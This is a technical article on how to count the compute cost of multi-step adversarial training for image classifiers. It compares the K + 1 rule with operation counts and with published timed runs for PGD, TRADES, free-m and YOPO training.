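# The compute cost of multi-step adversarial training and how it is counted

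## Adversarial training and the units of its cost

Adversarial training trains a neural network, usually an image classifier, so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an image do not change its answer. Before each update, the training program attacks the current batch of images by searching for the changes that most hurt the network's predictions. The network then learns from the attacked images instead of the originals. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, counted adversarial training among the few defences that stronger attacks had not yet defeated.

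Adversarial training searches for harmful changes to the inputs, and each step of the search uses the same kind of computation as learning does. Common recipes take seven or ten of these steps for every update. Training a robust classifier therefore takes several times as much computation as training an ordinary one, though the exact multiple depends on what one counts.

### Adversarial examples and the 8/255 bound

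*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an adversarial example as an ordinary input plus a small worst-case change that makes the model give a wrong answer with high confidence. Croce and Hein define the term formally for an image x that the classifier labels correctly. An image z is an adversarial example for x if the classifier puts z in a different class, z lies within a distance ε of x, and every pixel value in z is in the permitted range.

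Most of the research on cost uses CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images. Researchers usually measure the size of an attack by the largest change to any single colour value (the ℓ∞ norm) and limit it to ε = 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all 3,072 values in an image at once, each by up to eight levels in either direction.

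This setting is also the most commonly reported task on the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) set up in *RobustBench* to rank robust models. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the bound is unrealistically strong because even simple detectors pick out the attacked images almost perfectly. That objection concerns what a robust model is good for, but a shared bound is useful for comparing costs even if it is the wrong one, because changing ε changes how hard the training problem is.

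### The min-max objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the goal of adversarial training as a single formula:

> min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ, with every |δᵢ| ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the change to the image, and L for the loss, which grows as the network's answer gets worse. E is the average over the data.

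The inner maximization is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and searches for the permitted change δ that maximizes the loss on the image. The outer minimization is training, which adjusts the weights to minimize the average loss under those worst-case changes. Standard training is the same formula with δ fixed at zero, which removes the inner search and the compute it requires.

Nobody can solve the inner maximization problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the permitted range. Mądry and colleagues argued that an approximate search is good enough. They started 100,000 searches from random points around individual test images, and the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conceded that gradient-based search might miss isolated higher peaks. But if nearly every search ends at about the same loss, it is reasonable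 to run only one per image per update.

The outer minimisation also needs justification, because the worst-case change to the image depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, shows that for a smooth loss, the weight gradient at the worst-case image is a valid direction for reducing the min-max objective. The training program can therefore treat the attacked image as fixed data instead of differentiating through the attack. Real networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss is not smooth everywhere and the attack only approximates the maximum, but Mądry and colleagues found that the training loss still fell steadily.

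### The training loop

The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD. With K attack steps of size α, the training loop looks like this:

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch (x, y):
        delta = random values between -eps and +eps
        repeat K times:
            g     = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to delta
            delta = delta + alpha * sign(g)
            delta = clip(delta, -eps, +eps)
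            (also keep x + delta within the valid pixel range)
        h     = gradient of L(theta, x + delta, y) with respect to theta
        theta = theta - learning_rate * h
```

The sign function keeps only the sign of each gradient component, so each step moves a pixel value up or down by α. Clipping then brings any value past the bound back to it. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a bound of 8, on the 0–255 scale. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) used ten steps of 0.007 with a bound of 0.031, which is 8/255 rounded.

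Stored attacks lose strength during training because an attack fits the weights it was computed on, and the weights change after every batch. Attacking the dataset only once would therefore save a lot of compute but produce weaker training examples. Tests by Mądry and colleagues give an idea of how much strength an attack loses on other weights. Seven-step PGD computed on their robust CIFAR-10 network reduced its accuracy from 87.3% on clean images to 50.0%. The same attack left the network 64.2% accurate when computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% accurate when computed on a copy without adversarial training. Two separately trained networks differ far more than one network does from itself an epoch earlier, so these figures exaggerate the loss, but they show its direction. Goodfellow and colleagues had already argued in 2014 that training must keep renewing the examples so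 that they work against the current version of the model.

The K steps must also run one after another, because each gradient is taken at the point where the previous step ended. A program can attack all images in a batch in parallel and split the batch across several processors, but it cannot run the steps themselves in parallel.

### What one can count

For example, 50,000 images divided into batches of 128 make 390 full batches and one batch of 80, or 391 in all. An epoch is one pass through all 391 batches.

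A forward pass runs a batch through the network and computes the outputs and the loss. A backward pass works back from the loss through the layers to compute gradients, with respect to the weights for a training update or the pixels for an attack. One forward pass and one backward pass make one gradient computation, whether the gradient is for the weights or the pixels. Standard training needs one gradient computation per batch, which comes to 391 per epoch and 39,100 over 100 epochs.

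Zhang and colleagues also trained for 100 epochs with batches of 128, but used a ten-step attack. The attack adds ten gradient computations per batch, which brings the total for the run to 430,100 gradient computations. This follows the usual "K + 1" rule, where K is the number of attack steps. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), by Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, states the rule in forward and backward steps per batch. Both runs last 100 epochs and make 39,100 weight updates, so a reader who sees only the number of epochs cannot tell that one of them included an attack.

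Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are the individual additions and multiplications inside those passes. Suppose that a gradient computation takes three billion operations per image. The standard run then performs 1.5 × 10¹⁶ operations and the ten-step run 1.65 × 10¹⁷. Large totals often appear in petaflop-days. Mucsányi and colleagues give one petaflop-day as 10¹⁵ × 24 × 3,600 operations, so the ten-step run takes about 0.002 petaflop-days. A FLOP count depends on the network and the image size, not on the machine, so it does not measure running time.

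Wall-clock time, the elapsed time from the start of a run to its end, depends on the hardware. If one graphics processor (GPU) took 0.05 seconds per gradient computation, again an invented figure, the standard run would last about 33 minutes and the ten-step run about six hours. A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour. Four GPUs that shared every batch perfectly would finish the ten-step run in about an hour and a half but would still use about six GPU-hours. A GPU twice as fast would halve both figures without any change to the method, so GPU-hours from different hardware are not directly comparable.

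The slowdown factor is the cost of the adversarial run divided by the cost of a standard run with the same network, data and number of updates. In this example it is 11 when cost is measured in gradient computations, operations or hours, and 1 when it is measured in epochs. The first three match because of simplifying assumptions, such as that every pass takes the same time, which is not exactly true on real machines.

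### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

The amount of compute used for adversarial training is hard to interpret without a measure of the resulting robustness. The usual measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack. The attack must be stated because robust accuracy depends on it. For example, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network scored 56.1% against a one-step attack, 50.0% against seven-step PGD and 45.8% against twenty-step PGD.

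Even a long PGD attack can overestimate a network's robustness. Croce and Hein traced this partly to the fixed step size and partly to the usual loss, whose gradient can vanish numerically when the network is very confident. They proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks: two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and maximise different losses, the gradient-based attack FAB, and Square Attack, which uses only the network's outputs. They ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop exceeded ten percentage points. If a training method that uses little compute matches one that uses much more under a weak attack, the attack may simply have failed to reveal the difference in robustness.

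### Why one step was not enough

The attack that needs the least compute takes a single step. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which computes one gradient with respect to the image and moves every pixel value by the full ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. They did so partly to reduce compute, because earlier work had found adversarial examples with a general-purpose optimiser that needed too much compute to run inside a training loop. FGSM made adversarial training practical. On the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, this training cut a network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

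That test used the same one-step attack as the training, and the result did not carry over to stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues reported that, at large bounds, networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD. The one-step attack produces a very restricted set of examples, and the network overfits to them. At small bounds, the loss is often close enough to linear that one step gives nearly the same example as PGD, so FGSM is a reasonable choice. A related explanation is gradient masking, in which training makes the gradients less useful to the attack although harmful changes still exist within the bound. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports this as the reason FGSM-trained networks resisted attacks that used their own gradients better than attacks without access to those gradients.

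Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast Is Better than Free*, trained CIFAR-10 networks with FGSM at ε = 8/255 and varied the starting point of the training attack. When it started from the unmodified image, the network reached 85.18% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. When it started from a random point within the bound, accuracy against the same PGD attack was 44.01%. They attribute the failure to the full step from zero, which changes each pixel value by exactly ε or not at all, so the network never trains on anything in between. Another run supports this explanation and shows that a random start is not enough by itself. With a random start but a step of 16/255, long enough to push every value back to the edge of the permitted range, robust accuracy was again 0.00%.

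Tramèr and colleagues tried one-step training with a random start in 2017, but they used a narrower range and a different step size than later versions, and their networks did not withstand full PGD. Networks trained with seven steps did, and researchers accepted the extra computation because one-step training appeared not to work. One-step training with a random start has since come back into use, though it remains prone to catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robust accuracy during training.

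### Two variants that change the count

Zhang and colleagues' TRADES keeps the multi-step attack but changes the loss. The new loss is the ordinary error on clean images plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions of each image. A coefficient on the penalty sets how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. Each weight update uses both versions of the batch, whereas plain PGD training uses only the attacked one.

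*Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) introduces free-m training, which aims to reduce the compute that adversarial training needs. A single backward pass can yield the gradients for both the weights and the pixels, so the method uses each pass to update both. It repeats each batch m times in a row to give every image several attack steps, and divides the number of epochs by m to compensate. In the running example with m = 10, the program would go through the data ten times and repeat each batch ten times, for 39,100 gradient computations, the same as standard training. This can be counted as either ten epochs or a hundred, depending on the convention.

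Zhang and colleagues say that adversarial training is typically more than ten times slower than standard training. Shafahi and colleagues put the range at 3 to 30 times, depending on the number of attack steps. That range is too wide to be much use for planning a training run or judging a claim that a new method cuts the compute cost fivefold. Both tasks require a more precise figure and the unit it is measured in.

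## Counting passes and operations in one training step

One can estimate the slowdown by counting how often the training loop runs the network. For ten attack steps, counting the operations inside each run gives an estimate about 30% lower.

### The K + 1 rule

Each of the K attack steps takes one gradient computation, and the weight update takes one more on the resulting adversarial batch. With M batches per epoch and T epochs, training needs (K + 1)MT gradient computations, whereas standard training needs MT. The slowdown factor is therefore K + 1 if both runs use the same M and T.

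Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-Guided Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training*, write the formula this way, counting backward passes. They count 80 × M backward passes for ten epochs of seven-step PGD training and 20 × M for ten epochs of one-step training. *Efficient Adversarial Training With Data Pruning* (2022) uses a looser version, in which running time is proportional to network passes × data points × epochs, and proposes training on fewer images to save time. Training on half the images would halve the computation for both adversarial and standard training, so adversarial training would still take K + 1 times as much.

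Shafahi and colleagues say that adversarial training with K attack steps takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as standard training. Wong and colleagues write that a K-step attack makes training K times slower, which leaves out the weight update. The omission makes little difference for ten steps, where the factor is 10 instead of 11, but for one step it would imply no slowdown at all. When they discuss one-step training, however, Wong and colleagues count two backward passes per batch and equate one epoch with two standard epochs, which matches K + 1.

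Hou, Gao and Liu (2026), in *Fine-Grained Iterative Adversarial Attacks with Limited Computation Budget*, give "around 10×" for ten steps. *Adversarially-Trained Deep Nets Transfer Better* (2020) puts the compute for k-step training at "k orders of magnitude" above that of standard training, which literally means a factor of ten million for seven steps. However, the paper's explanation is that the inner loop has k more iterations, which supports a factor of about k.

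Shafahi and colleagues also state the assumption behind the rule, which is that a gradient with respect to the pixels takes about as much computation as a gradient with respect to the weights, since each requires a forward and a backward pass through the entire network. The number of passes is the same, but the two kinds of backward pass differ by a factor of two in operations.

### The three products in a layer

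Take a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. Let X be the matrix of inputs for a batch of B images, with n values per image, and let W be the n × p matrix of weights. The layer computes p outputs per image, Y. During the backward pass it receives G_Y, the gradient of the loss with respect to those outputs, from the layer above. Training then involves three matrix products:

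> forward pass: Y = X W
>
> gradient for the layer below: G_X = G_Y Wᵀ
>
> gradient for the weights: G_W = Xᵀ G_Y

Each product takes B × n × p multiplications and about as many additions. NVIDIA's *Linear/Fully-Connected Layers User's Guide* lists the same three products, which share these sizes but have them in different positions. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 1,024 outputs and a batch of 128, each product takes about 1.07 billion operations.

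Image classifiers consist mostly of convolutional layers, which slide a small grid of weights across the image, so each weight is used at many positions. The three computations are still equal in size. In the forward pass, a weight w multiplies an input value a, and the result is added to an output value y. In the backward pass, w multiplies the gradient at y to give part of the gradient at a, and a multiplies the gradient at y to give part of the gradient for w. Each combination of w, a and y in the layer therefore requires one multiplication in each computation. A layer with 3-by-3 grids and 64 channels in and out, working on a 32-by-32 image, has about 37.7 million such combinations. With one multiplication and one addition for each, that makes 75.5 million operations per image for each of the three computations.

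These counts are for the direct method of computing convolutions. NVIDIA documents that its cuDNN library can run convolutions either as matrix products or through transforms, and a transform can give the same result with a different number of operations.

A full backward pass therefore takes about as many operations as two forward passes, and a full gradient computation takes about as many as three. Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla reached the same 2:1 ratio in a 2021 analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, but found exceptions. The ratio is 1:1 for the first layer of a network in standard training, which doesn't need the gradient with respect to the data. Updating the weights adds two operations per weight for plain gradient descent and about 18 for Adam, a more elaborate optimiser. These updates can push the ratio towards 3:1 in fully connected networks with small batches, but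 they add very little in convolutional networks. The layer above has 36,864 weights, so a plain update takes about 74,000 operations, compared with 9.7 billion for one forward pass of 128 images through the layer.

Hobbhahn and Sevilla checked the ratio with a profiler, a program that records the operations a GPU performs. The profiler overcounted some operations and missed others, and they corrected for this by hand, so the measurement is weaker evidence than the derivation. Epoch AI made similar corrections in a companion piece and called a ratio of 2:1 "very likely".

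### Attack steps without weight gradients

An attack holds the weights fixed, so it has no use for G_W. It needs only G_X at each layer, down to the pixels. An attack step then costs one forward pass plus a backward pass of about the same size, or two forward passes in all. The weight update still costs three. K-step adversarial training therefore takes 2K + 3 forward passes' worth of operations per batch, compared with 3 for standard training:

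> slowdown factor = (2K + 3) / 3

In other words, each attack step adds two-thirds of a standard training step. The table compares this with the K + 1 rule.

| Attack steps K | K + 1 | (2K + 3) / 3 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 3 | 2.3 |
| 7 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 11 | 7.7 |
| 20 | 21 | 14.3 |
| 30 | 31 | 21.0 |

The saving grows from 17% with one attack step to 30% with ten, and it approaches one-third for very long attacks. In the earlier CIFAR-10 example, the ten-step run would need 1.15 × 10¹⁷ operations instead of 1.65 × 10¹⁷.

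The formula leaves out some small terms. A standard training step takes slightly less compute than three forward passes because, unlike the attack, it doesn't have to carry the gradient through the first layer to the pixels. The difference is small because a first layer that turns three colour channels into 64 needs only 3/64 of the computation of the 64-channel layer after it, and a deep network has many layers at least that large. Taking the sign of the gradient, making the step and clipping the result add a few operations for each of an image's 3,072 values.

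Hou and colleagues use both ways of counting without saying so. They estimate that an attack with 20 to 100 steps takes roughly 40 to 200 times as much compute as classifying the image once, which is equivalent to two forward passes per step. At that rate, training with a ten-step attack would take 7.7 times as much compute as standard training, but they give "around 10×".

Reducing the number of operations may not reduce running time by the same proportion, so the time saved has to be measured in timed runs. NVIDIA estimates that, for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs on one of its A100 processors, memory bandwidth rather than arithmetic limits the speed of all three products at batch sizes of 128 and below.

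### When the code gets the saving

Whether a program skips the weight gradients during the attack depends on how its author asks for the gradient. PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, records the operations of the forward pass in a graph and then works back through it. According to the documentation of its `backward` function, PyTorch by default accumulates gradients in all the "leaf" tensors that went into the result. Leaf tensors are arrays that the program supplied directly and did not compute from others. They normally include the weights as well as the change δ. An optional argument, `inputs`, restricts the gradients to the tensors that the caller names:

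```
# pixel and weight gradients: about 3 forward passes per step
loss.backward()

# pixel gradient only: about 2, if PyTorch skips the other products
loss.backward(inputs=[delta])
```

An attack written in the first way computes all the weight gradients at every step and never uses them. PyTorch adds new gradients to those already stored, so the program must also clear the unused ones before the weight update. For such code, the K + 1 rule is almost exact for operations as well as passes.

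The second comment is conditional because the documentation specifies which gradients the caller receives, not which products PyTorch skips. A note in the newer version describes a case in which PyTorch calls a gradient function it does not strictly need, with a warning not to rely on this behaviour. The lower-level software does allow the products to be computed separately. UXL Foundation's *Convolution*, a library documentation page, lists the forward computation, the backward computation and the weight update as distinct tasks. A programmer can also mark the weights as needing no gradient while the attack runs, then undo this before the update.

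Two teams could therefore run the same ten-step algorithm for the same number of epochs and obtain equally robust networks, while one performed 43% more operations than the other. Readers could not detect this difference from the step and epoch counts in a paper, but a FLOP counter running on the actual training loop would measure it.

### The count for TRADES

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, made such a count. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with a ten-step attack and the TRADES loss. PyTorch's FLOP counter gave 27 times the operations of one forward pass for each training step. They explain the total as follows:

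| Part of the training step | Cost in forward passes |
|---|---:|
| Ten attack steps, each with a forward pass and a pixel gradient | 20 |
| Forward pass on the clean images, for use in the attack | 1 |
| Forward passes on the clean and attacked images, for the loss | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights, through both sets of images | 4 |
| **Total** | **27** |

The TRADES attack searches for the change to an image that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, so it needs the clean outputs. One clean pass is enough for all ten steps because the weights do not change between steps. The final backward pass takes as much compute as four forward passes instead of two because the loss depends on both the clean and perturbed versions of every image, which doubles the effective batch size.

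Dividing the counter's total of 27 forward passes by the usual estimate of 3 for a standard step gives a slowdown of 9 times. The count also indicates that the code of Bartoldson and colleagues skipped the weight gradients during the attack. If it had computed them, each attack step would have been equivalent to three forward passes, and the total would have been 37, or 12.3 times a standard step.

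For K steps, the same sum gives 2K + 7 forward passes and a slowdown of (2K + 7) / 3, which is 7.0 for seven steps and 15.7 for twenty. TRADES adds four forward passes per batch to plain PGD training regardless of the attack's length, so the slowdown increases proportionally more for short attacks. It would rise from 1.7 to 3.0 for one step, but only from 14.3 to 15.7 for twenty.

Bartoldson and colleagues point out that a more efficient program could reuse the clean outputs from the attack when it computes the loss, which would save one forward pass and bring the total to 26. The program would have to keep the intermediate values of the clean pass until the weight update. The network would also have to behave identically in both passes, but some common layers work differently in training and test modes.

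The factor of 9 applies to ten-step adversarial training with TRADES, in code that skips the unused gradients, although Bartoldson and colleagues attach it to ten-step adversarial training in general in their main text. It is fairly close to the 11 given by the K + 1 rule only because the rule overestimates the compute for the attack steps and underestimates it for the weight update, and these errors partly cancel.

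### Changing the number of steps

Starting the attack from one random point adds no passes, but R restarts of K steps take R × K attack steps. The program also has to find which restart ended at the highest loss, which can take one more forward pass for each. Ten steps with two restarts would then take as much compute as 45 forward passes per batch, or 15 times standard training, compared with 7.7 times for a single start. Wong and colleagues note that several random restarts typically improve the search for the worst change, but they used them only for testing and trained from a single start.

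Stopping the attack early can reduce the compute needed for training. Wang and colleagues cite Friendly Adversarial Training, which does this with PGD. For such a method, K in the formulas is the average number of steps per image. If a ten-step attack stopped after four steps on average, the slowdown would fall from 7.7 to 3.7. This saving requires removing finished images from the batch. Otherwise, every image is processed until the last one is done. The pass count also cannot be used to determine whether the shorter attack trains an equally robust network.

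Other methods vary the number of steps during training. Wang and colleagues' method begins with one pass per batch and adds more later. In one version it adds a pass every three epochs, so ten epochs take 3 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 3 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 22 passes per batch, compared with 80 for seven-step PGD. No single value of K describes such a run, so one has to add up the passes epoch by epoch.

### One backward pass for both gradients

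Free-m training gets the pixel gradient with almost no extra computation because it shares a backward pass with the weight gradients. That pass already computes G_X in every layer except the first, so one more product in the first layer gives the pixel gradient. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), a review, describes this as sharing the common components of the chain rule. Each repeat of a batch therefore takes about as much computation as three forward passes, the same as a standard training step.

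Ordinary PGD training cannot use one backward pass to update both the image and the weights, because it uses the weight gradient only at the final attacked image. Free-m uses the weight gradient at every intermediate image, so the weights change during the attack, whereas PGD keeps them fixed. Free-m updates the weights before it changes the image, so each pixel gradient comes from the old weights.

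The total depends on the number of epochs, T. Wang and colleagues give the total as rMT for r repeats. Shafahi and colleagues had shortened the schedule, but Wang and colleagues ran Free-8 for ten epochs, as many as seven-step PGD, so both methods took 80 × M backward passes.

Free-8 and seven-step PGD can require different numbers of operations despite their equal pass counts. For each batch in each epoch, Free-8 uses as many operations as 8 × 3 = 24 forward passes. Seven-step PGD uses as many as 2 × 7 + 3 = 17 if its code skips the unused weight gradients, in which case Free-8 would need 41% more operations. If the PGD code computes those gradients and discards them, the two methods need the same number.

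### Gradient penalties

Some defences, such as the Jacobian regularisation mentioned by Shafahi and colleagues, add a penalty to the loss for how steeply the network's output or loss changes with the pixels. Training on such a penalty requires differentiating a gradient. PyTorch supports this with its `create_graph` option, which records the backward pass as a graph of its own.

When the penalty applies to the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, counting the matrix products in each layer gives an estimate of the compute required. Computing that gradient takes a forward pass and a backward pass with the same number of operations, which is equivalent to two forward passes. Because the penalty is part of the training loss, training must then differentiate through both passes. Differentiating a matrix product takes two more products of the same size, so this adds the equivalent of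 four forward passes. The total is equivalent to six forward passes, twice the compute of a standard training step.

With K attack steps beforehand, the factor becomes (2K + 6) / 3. One-step training with such a penalty would take about 2.7 times as much compute as standard training, compared with 2.3 times for two-step PGD. This factor is derived rather than measured with a FLOP counter, and a penalty on all of the network's outputs instead of the loss value could take more compute.

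Adversarial training avoids second-order terms of the same kind by treating the attacked image as fixed data instead of differentiating through the attack.

### Recomputing only part of the network

The counts so far assume that every attack step runs through the whole network. YOPO (You Only Propagate Once), which the review also covers, avoids this. While the weights are fixed, a change to the image can affect the network only through the first layer. YOPO therefore makes one full pass, stores the gradient at the first layer's output, and reuses it for several updates of the image. Each extra update involves only the first layer, which in the example above takes less than a twentieth of the computation of the 64-channel layer. The stored gradient becomes less accurate as the image changes, so the updates only approximate true PGD steps.

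Hou and colleagues extend the idea with a method that decides at each attack step which layers to recompute. They measured how much the values inside a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, change from one attack step to the next on CIFAR-10. The changes shrank quickly after the first few steps, at different rates in different layers, and were much smaller in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. Much of the computation in later steps therefore reproduces almost the same values.

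Hou and colleagues calculate the compute an attack uses by adding up the compute for every layer it recomputes. Stopping early is a special case in which the program recomputes every layer up to some step and none after it, so for a given compute budget, the best layer-by-layer schedule is at least as strong as the best early-stopped attack. Finding that schedule is much harder than choosing when to stop, because ten steps and 18 layers give 2¹⁸⁰ possible schedules, about 10⁵⁴, and testing each one means running the attack. Reusing stored values also interrupts the normal flow of gradients, so Hou and colleagues use an approximate gradient in the backward pass.

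When each attack step recomputes only part of the network, the number of steps is a poor measure of compute. Twenty steps that each recompute half of the network's operations use about as much compute as ten full steps, but a paper could accurately describe them as a twenty-step attack.

### Peak memory

The attack multiplies the number of operations but barely changes peak memory, the largest amount of memory in use at any one time. A backward pass needs the intermediate values that the forward pass stored at each layer. By default, PyTorch frees these values after each backward pass, so the next attack step can reuse that memory. Ten attack steps therefore need no more memory than one, and one attack step needs no more than a weight update on a batch of the same size. The program must also store the change δ and its gradient, but each has only 3,072 values per image, while a single 64-channel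 layer at full resolution outputs 65,536.

Methods that keep more than one graph or batch at a time need more memory. TRADES has to store intermediate values for both the clean and the attacked images until the weight update, which roughly doubles the memory those values take up. A gradient penalty needs the graphs of both the forward and backward passes. A program that differentiated through the whole attack would have to keep the graphs of all K steps, so its memory use would grow with K. Plain PGD training does none of this, so a batch that fits on a GPU for standard training will usually fit for adversarial training too, and the increase is almost entirely in running time.

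## Measured slowdowns in timed runs

The two counting rules differ only in how long they assume an attack step takes. Let r be the time of one attack step divided by the time of one standard training step. Training with a K-step attack then takes 1 + rK times as long as standard training. The K + 1 rule assumes that r is 1, and the operation count, (2K + 3) / 3, assumes that r is two-thirds. Timing both kinds of training on the same machine gives the actual r. In published timings it ranges from about 0.3 to 1.3, so neither rule is accurate in every case.

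### Standard and adversarial runs compared

Gupta, Dube and Verma came closest to a test that changes only the attack in *Improving the affordability of robustness training for DNNs*. They trained two CIFAR-10 networks for 155 epochs on two NVIDIA V100 GPUs, using the same hyperparameters with and without a ten-step attack. The attack raised the training time from 1.1 to 6.8 hours for ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, and from 2.2 to 14.7 hours for WideResNet-28-10. The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is how many times wider its layers are than in the basic design.

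Shafahi and colleagues timed the training of a WideResNet-32-10. On CIFAR-10, standard training took 780 minutes and training with a seven-step attack took 5,418 minutes. On CIFAR-100, which is the same size, standard training took 811 minutes, two-step training 2,053 and seven-step training 5,157. They say seven-step training of a WideResNet takes about four days on a Titan X, and 5,418 minutes is 3.8 days, so they probably used that GPU. The CIFAR-100 timings are the better evidence because they trained the two-step and seven-step networks themselves, whereas their CIFAR-10 accuracy figures came from a network that Mądry's group had released.

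Free-m training should take as long as standard training, so comparing their run times gives an idea of how much such timings vary. "Adversarial Training for Free!" reports 811 minutes for standard training on CIFAR-100 and between 767 and 816 minutes for the free-m runs. Differences of about 5% between single runs are therefore too small to interpret.

The largest slowdown is a factor of 11.6, reported in *You Only Propagate Once* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced YOPO. For a 34-layer WideResNet on CIFAR-10, standard training took 233 minutes and ten-step PGD training took 2,713. Training with three attack steps took 1,134 minutes, and with five it took 1,574. *Accelerating Adversarial Training on Under-Utilized GPU*, by Zhan, Wang and Xiong, cites the standard and ten-step times, converted to 3.88 and 45.22 hours, to illustrate how slow adversarial training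 is.

Two newer papers timed single epochs instead of whole runs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Ignition Phase*, trained ResNet-50 with batches of 128 on an RTX 4090D. An epoch took 19.25 seconds with standard training and 123.85 seconds with a 20-step attack. Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, trained a small convolutional network on MNIST with batches of 30 on an RTX 3090. Their epochs took 7.8 seconds with one attack step and 110.5 seconds with 40. They did not list a time for a standard epoch, so the table uses the 5.4 seconds implied by a line they fitted to their timings.

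The measured factors are calculated from the published times.

| Source | Network and data | GPU | K | Measured factor | K + 1 | (2K + 3) / 3 |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | probably Titan X | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.3 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-100 | probably Titan X | 7 | 6.4 | 8 | 5.7 |
| Shafahi and colleagues | WideResNet-32-10, CIFAR-10 | probably Titan X | 7 | 6.9 | 8 | 5.7 |
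| Zhang and colleagues, YOPO paper | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | unconfirmed | 3 | 4.9 | 4 | 3.0 |
| Zhang and colleagues, YOPO paper | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | unconfirmed | 5 | 6.8 | 6 | 4.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, YOPO paper | WideResNet-34, CIFAR-10 | unconfirmed | 10 | 11.6 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | two V100s | 10 | 6.2 | 11 | 7.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | two V100s | 10 | 6.7 | 11 | 7.7 |
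| Johnson and Rim | small convolutional network, MNIST | RTX 3090 | 10 | 6.0 (estimated) | 11 | 7.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, *Ignition Phase* | ResNet-50 | RTX 4090D | 20 | 6.4 | 21 | 14.3 |
| Johnson and Rim | small convolutional network, MNIST | RTX 3090 | 40 | 20.5 (estimated) | 41 | 27.7 |

The operation count is closer than the K + 1 rule to the measured factor in seven of the eleven rows, but it is still not a reliable forecast. Ten attack steps slowed training by a factor of 6.0 to 11.6. The factors from Shafahi and colleagues lie between the two predictions, those from the YOPO paper lie above both, and all the others lie below both. The measured factor for twenty steps is 6.4, less than a third of the 21 that the K + 1 rule predicts.

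### Fixed time and time per attack step

Johnson and Rim describe their timings with a straight line:

> T(K) ≈ 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch

Johnson and Rim interpret the 5.4 seconds as the time for a standard epoch and the 2.65 seconds as the time for one attack step on every training image. The line matches the measured times to within about 3% for one step and 1.5% for the longer attacks. This line gives r = 0.49, so training with 40 steps takes about 20 times as long as standard training. In their introduction, however, they repeat the common estimate that training with K steps takes roughly K times as much compute, which would be 40 times for this attack.

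A line is more useful than a single multiplier because some costs, such as loading a batch and updating the weights, arise once per weight update, while others arise at every attack step. A multiplier combines both kinds of cost, so it is correct only for the number of steps in the run it came from. Dividing the time for the 40-step epoch by 40 gives about 2.8 seconds, but an epoch with one attack step actually took 7.8 seconds. Fitting a line takes only two timed runs with different values of K, and a third run can check it.

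The line also allows comparisons with methods that have no attack steps. Johnson and Rim's own method replaces the attack with a penalty on the network's response in certain directions, which it computes during the forward pass. An epoch takes 12.7 seconds, equivalent to about 2.8 PGD steps on the line. Dividing by the standard epoch time gives a factor of 2.4, which the K + 1 rule would convert to only 1.4 steps, half the correct equivalent.

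Two of the other studies timed more than one attack length, which is enough to fit a line to each study's results too. The last column gives the time per attack step divided by the fixed time.

| Source | Fitted line | Timed standard run | Step ÷ fixed time |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Shafahi and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 811 + 621K minutes | 811 minutes | 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues, YOPO paper | 451 + 226K minutes | 233 minutes | 0.50 |
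| Johnson and Rim | 5.4 + 2.65K seconds per epoch | none | 0.49 |

A line through the times of the two PGD runs reported by Shafahi and colleagues predicts the time of their standard run to within a minute. This is good evidence that the standard and PGD runs made the same number of updates under the same conditions, and that r was about 0.77 for this network and machine.

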